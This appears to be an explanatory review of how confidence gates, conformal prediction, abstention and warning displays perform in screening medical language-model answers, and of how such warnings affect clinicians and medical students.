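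Rajesh and colleagues chose these cut-offs after seeing the results, and they say a clinic would have to fix its threshold beforehand and recheck it as its patients change. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.85 released 56% of cases in both groups, but 86% of the released predictions were right in the first group and 92% in the second. Matching the doctor's prescription is also an imperfect standard, since doctors sometimes prescribe what is affordable or in stock.

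#### Weighing a missed error against a false alarm

A threshold implies a judgement about costs. Let M be the cost of releasing a wrong answer and F the cost of withholding a right one. If an answer has a probability q of being wrong, withholding it is worthwhile when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, or

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, the same as in the ovarian tumour example. *MedSafe-Dx* assigns 7 penalty points for missing a danger and 1 for escalating a patient who needs only routine care, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%.

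At an error rate of 5%, the average answer flagged by GPT-4o's filter has an 11.9% chance of being wrong, just under that threshold. If a missed error is 7 times as harmful as a false alarm, the gate would prevent about 270 points of harm but cause 285 points through false alarms, so releasing every answer would be slightly better. For the gate to prevent as much harm as it causes, a missed error would have to be about 7.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, or about 39 times at an error rate of 1%. A stricter cut-off could still be worthwhile if the most suspect answers were wrong often enough.

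The weight given to a missed serious case relative to a needless escalation can change which system looks safer. In the *MedSafe-Dx* results, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15.0% of serious cases and needlessly escalated 16.9% of benign ones. GPT-5.2 missed only 2.0% but needlessly escalated 40.4%. With misses weighted 7 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 60.9 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is as good as escalating everyone. If the two errors counted equally, Claude Haiku 4.5 would come out slightly ahead. Cortico Health Technologies took the 7 to 1 ratio from emergency triage, where the accepted error rates are about 5% of serious cases rated too low and 35% of milder cases rated too high. The company calls the ratio provisional and says it is not a measurement of harm.

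A single ratio of M to F won't suit every question, because a wrong insulin dose can kill, while a wrong date for a drug's approval rarely matters. Most detectors estimate only how likely an error is, so a hospital could set M separately for each type of question. It would withhold any answer with more than a 1% chance of being wrong if M were 99 times F, or more than a 20% chance if M were 4 times F.

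Such rules work only if the detector's score is a calibrated probability. Tang and Chen (2026) write in *OmniMed-Jev* that overconfidence lets errors pass with too little scrutiny, while underconfidence leaves people to handle cases the system could have dealt with.

#### A ceiling that no threshold can raise

The gate can select only from answers the model has already given. As a first check, Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the accuracy of the released answers. If the model is right in a share a of all cases and the gate releases a share r, the limit is a/r, capped at 100%. Of the eight small open models in their main comparison, the best ranked the right diagnosis first in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. If the gate released a tenth of that model's answers to these cases, at most 46% of them would be right, even with a perfect detector. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the limit is 100%,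 so the accuracy would depend on the detector.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that derive a threshold from examples with known answers and attach a guarantee to it. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to multiple-choice medical questions with a target of 90%. In their simpler version, the procedure has four steps:

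1. Set aside some questions with known answers for calibration (30% of the questions in this study).
2. For each of them, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. Find the value that 90% of these scores don't exceed.
4. For a new question, calculate the same score for every option and keep the options at or below that value.

If the value in step 3 is 0.85, the procedure keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four options 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, only one remains. If it gives them 0.48, 0.31, 0.14 and 0.07, two remain. A gate could release answers when one option remains and send the other questions to a doctor. Machcha and colleagues found that accuracy was generally lower when more options remained. The method needs the option probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for its reasoning models.

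The remaining options are guaranteed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds for any data distribution, provided that the cases are exchangeable. Exchangeable roughly means that the new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, including those the gate withholds. Suppose that 40 of 100 questions have sets with only one option, and the gate releases those 40 answers. Under the guarantee, the correct option can be missing from 10 of the 100 sets, and all 10 could be among those 40. Then 25% of the released answers would be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

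#### Limiting the errors among released answers

Wang and colleagues used a related method, Learn-then-Test, which directly limits the error rate among released answers. For each possible threshold, they counted how many calibration questions it would release and how many of those answers were wrong. They calculated how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit. For example, with a limit of 15%, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 released answers is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. The method accepts a threshold only if this chance is small enough after a correction for testing many thresholds. It then picks the accepted threshold that releases the most answers.

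They applied this to the MedQA questions on which the small model Qwen3-8B gave the same answer eight times. With a limit of 15%, the gate released 55% of these questions, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of the released answers were wrong. With more calibration questions, it released 89% of the unanimous questions at the same limit. It could then also meet a limit of 10%, but released only 22% of them. A weak detector reduces the number of answers the gate can release, but the guarantee still holds. Even a limit of 10% is high for answers that nobody checks before they reach a patient.

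### How the guarantee breaks

The guarantee stops applying when the new cases differ from the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested this with kidney disease prediction models, not language models, again with a target of 90%. When the models moved from their original dataset to patients from MIMIC, a large US hospital database, the predictions included the correct answer for only 22 to 25% of patients. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A gate that released every single-answer prediction would have released nearly all of these two models' predictions.

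Checking the calibration data beforehand may not reveal the problem. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks with data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of predictions that included the correct answer ranged from 84 to 100% in validation, but from 12 to 100% in later data. In every task, standard statistical tests detected that the data had changed, but they couldn't distinguish the tasks where the method still worked from those where it failed badly.

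A change in the questions can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues combined calibration questions from MedQA and another medical exam set, no threshold passed at any limit they tried, because the error rates of the two question sets differed. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. On a general-knowledge benchmark, this kept the share of answer sets containing the correct answer closer to the target. The method still needs calibration questions that are similar enough to the new ones.

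A new model version also changes the scores used to set the threshold, as the radiology study's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed. A hospital that updates its model would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold on new answers, even if its patients and questions stayed the same.

Even without any change, the method can do worse for some groups than its average shows. If it works for 92% of 900 common cases and 72% of 100 unusual ones, it reaches 90% overall. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports this pattern in medical data, where standard conformal prediction met its overall target but fell short for several clinically important groups.

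### Misplaced confidence in rare and unfamiliar cases

Rare diseases are a hard test for a gate because the model has seen few examples of them. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the small open models ranked the right diagnosis first in about 40% of less rare cases and at most 5% of ultra-rare ones, but their stated confidence did not fall in proportion. One model's confidence still separated right from wrong ultra-rare diagnoses well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but the values were much too high. A threshold tuned on common diseases would have released far too many wrong diagnoses.

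Jiang and colleagues also tested Exomiser, a program that uses a patient's symptoms to rank possible genetic causes. Its top score did not reliably indicate whether its first suggestion was right. The gap between the top two scores was a better indicator. In the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the widest gap, 29.0% of first suggestions were right, compared with 13.3% overall, but that still left 71% wrong.

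Overconfidence can be confined to one kind of patient. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was usually too cautious, with 100% accuracy in most conditions and an average confidence between 75 and 85%. For moderate Alzheimer-type impairment with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, but its average confidence was still 73%. Nine trials are too few for a firm estimate, but a calibration summary across all conditions would have hidden the problem.

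The direction of the error can also change with the type of document. According to *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026), GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident when it extracted facts from US drug labels. It was overconfident on the sections about use in children, and models from the same family were overconfident on radiology reports. Lowering every confidence value by the same amount would improve the results for radiology reports and worsen them for most of the labels.

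Neurologists who reviewed a general-purpose model's reasoning on the Ugandan cases found that its errors reflected Western prescribing defaults rather than local practice. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that his team had seen models make fluent recommendations for patients from unfamiliar contexts with the same stated confidence as for a textbook case.

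A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group of patients, but each threshold requires labelled cases from that group, and there may be too few for rare diseases.

### How many answers someone would have to check

To estimate how many errors a gate releases, auditors have to check a random sample of unflagged answers. If u is the true error rate among all unflagged answers, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − u)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−un) when u is small. This chance falls to 5% when un is about 3, so auditors who find no errors in n answers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

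If auditors check 300 answers and find no errors, they can put the error rate below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free answers, or 250 hours of a clinician's time at five minutes per answer. If they find one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of answers checked, so they need about 4,700 answers to show a rate below 0.1%. The cardiology audit checked only 100 accepted statements, which left a plausible range of 0.7 to 6.7% for the error rate.

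The audit has a good chance of success only if the true error rate is well below the limit. A sample of 3,000 will be free of errors only about 22% of the time if the true rate is 0.05%, and about 74% of the time if it is 0.01%. At the 1.7% error rate from the worked example, auditors would expect to find about 51 errors.

These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error. If they overlook one in five, the required sample rises from 3,000 to 3,750. The bound also applies only to the mix of answers they sampled. They would need about 30,000 answers to show the same bound for each of ten specialties, and a new model version would require a new audit.

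Measuring sensitivity requires a different sample, one with enough wrong answers. With 100 wrong answers, a sensitivity estimate of 77% has a confidence interval of about 68% to 84%. Auditors would have to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors at an error rate of 5%, and about 10,000 at 1%.

### Letting the model abstain

A simpler alternative to a gate is to tell the model to abstain when it can't answer safely. Researchers often test this by removing the correct option from exam questions. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) added an "I abstain" option and presented it as a safety-critical decision. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question.

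In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured how much a safety instruction helps. They removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions, mixed these with 250 intact ones, and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option anyway.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Safety instructions |
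|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The safety instructions reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other models improved while losing only about one percentage point of accuracy.

The models were better at recognising danger than at recognising missing information. With ordinary instructions, they answered prematurely 73 to 96% of the time when open-ended health questions lacked important details but showed no sign of an emergency. When questions lacked details but also showed signs of urgency, the rate was 5 to 36%. Language models judged these answers, so the exact rates are less certain than those for the multiple-choice questions.

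#### When a model abstains, is it right to?

The human evaluation of MedAbstain, a benchmark by Machcha and colleagues, allows a direct comparison with a detector. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to remove a key fact from each exam question and gave models the option to abstain. Annotators reviewed 49 of these questions and judged that abstaining was appropriate in 38. The Qwen models under review abstained in 5 of those 38 cases and in 2 of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues report this as 71% precision and 13% recall, and conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily.

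This precision looks less favourable given the base rate. Abstaining was appropriate in 78% of all 49 cases, so picking seven cases at random would have given about the same precision. The models abstained slightly more often when it wasn't needed (18% of those cases) than when it was (13%). Seven abstentions are too few to rule out that the models did better than chance, but they give no evidence that they did.

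Other work suggests that abstention contains some information. Jain, Gupta and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, found that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were less confident on the questions where they abstained. But many models seldom abstain. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that a wrong verdict given without abstaining provides no signal for sending the case to a physician.

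Models also differ in what they do with the same information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 the same 50 synthetic cases, each with 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence, Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases, while GPT did so in 2%. Compared with letting Qwen only answer or abstain, the three options prevented some of its wrong diagnoses but also some of its right ones.

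A hospital can adjust a gate's threshold and measure the effect. How often a model abstains is harder to control, since it depends on training and on the wording of the instructions. But published abstention and detection rates aren't directly comparable, because abstention tests mostly use questions that nobody could answer properly, while a detector's sensitivity is measured on ordinary questions that the model got wrong.

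### Uses that don't require releasing unread answers

Whether a gate makes care safer depends on what it replaces. If 1,000 answers with 50 errors would otherwise reach patients without review, GPT-4o's filter would stop about 39 of the errors. If a doctor already reads all 1,000 and catches 45 errors, letting the 676 unflagged answers skip review would more than double the errors that reach patients, from 5 to at least 11.

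Using the detector's scores to order a review queue avoids that risk, provided that the doctor still reads as many answers as before. Suppose the doctor has time to check 100 of the 1,000 answers. A random 100 would contain about 5 errors, while a random 100 of the flagged answers would contain about 12. Starting with the highest scores should catch even more errors if the detector ranks answers well. The scores needn't be calibrated probabilities, because only their order matters.

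A system can also show an answer without recommending it. In the setting Jiang and colleagues describe, a clinician still sees the full list of possible diagnoses when confidence is low, but the system doesn't recommend the first one. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) proposes marking low-confidence sentences in a drafted report so that a radiologist can check those findings more closely.

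The signal can trigger more computing instead of human review. In Jain and colleagues' approach, the system searches a structured database of medical terms and relationships only when the model abstains. A false alarm then causes an extra database search but doesn't add to the doctor's workload.

All of these uses still require reviewing a random sample of low-scoring answers. If doctors check only the highest-scoring answers, they will never discover a group of errors that the detector consistently scores low.

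## What happens when a warning reaches a clinician or a student?

Estimates of how well a safety gate would work usually assume that when the AI withholds an answer, clinicians decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states and found that it isn't fully true (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

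### Withholding wrong predictions from clinicians

The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of these, so each case required three separate decisions.

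Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see an AI score from 0 to 100 for each cause. The other 134 saw the same display, except that a gate replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message didn't mean the AI had ruled out that cause.

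The table shows results for the hard subset, the predictions that the gate was set to withhold. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

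Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them restored 5. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant, but missed treatments rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. Withholding predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

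No hospital could build this gate, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. They write that it withheld every wrong prediction, plus a few right ones to make it more realistic. In an appendix, however, they describe it as catching "most, but not all" harmful cases and report an average accuracy of 91% for the predictions that remained visible, so a few wrong ones may have stayed on screen. Clinicians missed more treatments with this gate even though about 89% of the predictions it withheld were wrong, compared with about one in eight for GPT-4o's image filter at a 5% error rate.

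One possible reason is that clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check beforehand. Another is that the visible scores drew their attention to the other causes. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. Tiredness may have contributed too, because the cases without AI always came first.

#### Experience with AI

The effect seemed to depend on whether clinicians had used a decision support tool before.

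| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no AI experience | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Accuracy, AI experience | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Missed treatments, no AI experience | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Missed treatments, AI experience | 35% | 38% | 37% |

Withholding wrong predictions fully restored the accuracy of the 78 clinicians experienced with AI but restored only 3 of the 12 points that the 181 others had lost. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

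#### What carries over to language models

The AI in this study was a diagnostic classifier that used chest X-rays, laboratory results and other patient data to produce three scores, with no text. A language model also gives reasons, which might help a clinician spot an error or might make the error more persuasive. The 12-point loss therefore can't be used to predict how a chatbot's wrong answer would affect a clinician.

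The effect of deferral may also depend on what the reader can still see. Deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions in an earlier wildlife conservation experiment, cited by Jabbour and colleagues, in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none. A chatbot that withholds its whole answer resembles that experiment, while a drafted summary with one diagnosis removed is closer to the hospital study because the reader still sees the other diagnoses.

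### Warnings on a language model's advice

Clinicians often follow a language model's errors when nothing warns them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice for three cases. These physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

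That figure is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians didn't have to open the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in a similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the advice. The light was red if their average rating was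 below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the loss in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and physicians. The result is the most direct evidence here that a warning can help doctors use a language model's advice. But the physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the light. The published summary also doesn't give separate results for red, orange and green advice, so the physicians may have checked all the advice more carefully or only the advice with a red light. Three strong models may also detect planted errors more easily than the errors a model makes on its own.

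In a smaller study, Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors, edit summaries with hallucination flags on single sentences. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences. The researchers did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so the other 44% could include both sentences that were never flagged and sentences whose flags the clinicians dismissed. The clinicians' comments on the system were mixed.

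### When an answer looks safe

A detector also affects how people read the answers it doesn't flag. The closest evidence comes from research on citations, which reassure readers much as a verifier's "supported" verdict does. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from the open model Llama 4 Scout, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own.

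Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no cited passage supporting the model kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought a cited passage supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23 (35%), even though they had already committed to it.

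The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations seemed convincing. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the model's answer. The study therefore doesn't show that the citations caused physicians to change their minds.

The physicians' judgements were a useful but incomplete error signal. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the citations and the researchers took the majority view. The published percentages imply these counts:

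| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 13 | 25 | 38 |
| At least one supporting citation | 11 | 143 | 154 |
| Total | 24 | 168 | 192 |

Flagging every answer that lacked a supporting citation would have caught 54% of the wrong answers, and 34% of the flagged answers would have been wrong. The other 11 wrong answers seemed to have evidence behind them, and physicians were most likely to give up a right answer in such cases.

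#### Showing uncertainty to the public

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested uncertainty displays on 192 US adults with degrees but no medical jobs. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded by their token probability.

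None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 66% without them and 62 to 65% with them. Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, about equally for right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. People may have agreed more because they took unshaded words as confirmed, although a high token probability only shows that the wording was predictable.

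Showing people a confidence score for each reasoning step discouraged them from checking the answer. They clicked a link in the answer on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer's reliability instead of looking elsewhere. The researchers deliberately kept the model's scores, which were often overconfident, so a more accurate signal might have worked better.

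How an answer is presented may affect specialists too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

### False alarms and everyday use

False alarms can cause errors as well as waste time. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electronic prescribing in which mistaken alerts increased prescribing errors overall. A doctor who trusts a false hallucination flag could similarly remove a correct dose from a note.

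Repeated false alarms may also teach clinicians to ignore flags. If one flag in eight is right, a doctor who dismisses all of them will be correct seven times out of eight. The experiments described here were too short to show whether this happens with hallucination warnings. Clinicians spent about 20 minutes on the respiratory failure study, and the traffic light trial was planned as a single session of about 75 minutes. To measure this effect, researchers would need to follow the same clinicians for weeks and record how often they open a flag or change the text, and whether they still catch real errors.

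Clinicians may also rely on AI less in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared information for specialists before consultations. The researchers could not reliably tell notes by doctors who had used the chatbot from notes by those who had not, which they interpret as evidence against direct copying. But this doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a serious error in the chatbot's output.

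### Why learners depend more on the signal

An expert can check a warning against their own knowledge, but a student often asks the question because they don't know the answer. The student is therefore less able to dismiss a false alarm or notice an error that the detector missed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions almost hid the difference in skill, so a teacher who sees only a student's results with a good AI could misjudge the student's ability.

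*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a smaller gap in radiography, also with an AI that was not a language model. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.8 among all participants. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both groups.

Checking an answer is harder for learners because they may not know which source to trust or how to interpret it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is hard to verify. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* adds that students and residents may lack confidence in their own skills.

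Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied 185 second-year medical students after a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. The researchers conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But the rating was a weak test of that, because students rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning, not whether it had helped.

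### Can trainees find hallucinations themselves?

More advanced trainees may notice serious errors without a detector. In *Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation*, Leong, Nambiar and colleagues (2025) studied 21 anaesthesiology residents in Singapore who took a mock exam. A customised version of GPT-4 graded their answers and wrote feedback. Residents and examiners then checked its output for hallucinations, defined as incorrect information that could cause moderate to major patient harm, and deviations, defined as departures from usual practice that were unlikely to cause harm.

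| | Candidates (67 responses) | Examiners (249 responses) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations labelled | 10 (15%) | 57 (23%) | 0.21 |
| Deviations labelled | 21 (31%) | 168 (68%) | <0.001 |

The similar hallucination rates don't show that candidates were as good as examiners at finding hallucinations. The groups rated different sets of responses, and the candidates' set may have contained more or fewer errors. With only 67 responses from candidates, the data are compatible with candidates labelling hallucinations anywhere from 18 percentage points less often than examiners to 2 points more often. The study also had no independent reference for which labels were right, so it measured how often people reported a hallucination rather than how often they correctly found one.

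The gap in deviations is much larger, although the same problems apply. Recognising a departure from usual practice takes experience, and even these candidates had at least 32 months of it in anaesthesia. Most of the confirmed errors in the cardiology audit were close to the correct statement, and such subtle mistakes could be a particular problem for learners. First-year students would probably miss more of them.

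Educators appear to have little evidence on whether warnings help students learn. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, published in November 2026, screened 1,209 records and included 21 sources. Only 5 were empirical studies, and these evaluated models or ways to make them more reliable. None tested how students react to a flag, and the one that focused on learning support did not evaluate its tool with users. The review's selection is incomplete, since it omits the Singapore study.

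#### When invented detail is part of the lesson

*Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* shows why a detector built for clinical notes could fail in a teaching tool. Four anaesthetic trainees, all investigators on the study, questioned GPT-4o about five simulated patients. Two reviewers judged 543 of its 547 answers appropriate and found no harmful fabrications. In the other four, the model wrongly said that information in the script, such as an electrocardiogram result, was unavailable.

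In 79 answers (14.4%), the model added details not in the script, such as a 20-year smoking history or a pain score of 8 out of 10. The researchers had encouraged this to make the patients more realistic, and the reviewers considered every addition medically plausible. A verifier that compared the answers with the script could have flagged all 79 without finding any that the reviewers considered faulty. It would probably have missed the four real failures, because those answers left information out.

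The study did not measure whether anyone learned more. None of the 547 answers contained a harmful hallucination, so the true rate for similar questions is probably below about 0.5%, but students might ask less predictable questions than anaesthetic trainees do.

### Using a flag as a prompt to check

For a student, a false alarm on a true statement can mean learning that something correct is wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 revision statements, 10 of them false. A detector flags 6 of the false statements and 9 of the true ones. The result depends on what the student does with the flags:

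| Student's response | False statements accepted | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flags | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects every flagged statement | 4 | 9 |
| Checks flagged statements in a reliable source | 4 | 0 |

A student who rejects every flagged statement makes 13 mistakes, compared with 10 for one who ignores the detector. If rejecting a correct statement is as bad as accepting a wrong one, rejecting flagged statements helps only when more than half of the flags are right. In the cardiology audit, 47% were. A student who looks up the 15 flagged statements instead makes only 4 mistakes.

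A warning works best when it points to a specific claim and the student can open and understand a suitable source. A student knows what to look up after reading "Check the maximum daily dose", but not after seeing a red mark on a page of text. The student should then find the exact sentence in the source that confirms or contradicts the claim, because a cited passage may not support it. In the dermatology study, physicians judged that only 61% of the individual cited passages supported the model's answer.

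Teachers can make this check part of the exercise by asking students to record the passage they found and explain whether it settles the point. The exercise should also include some unflagged statements, since that is where the four remaining errors are.
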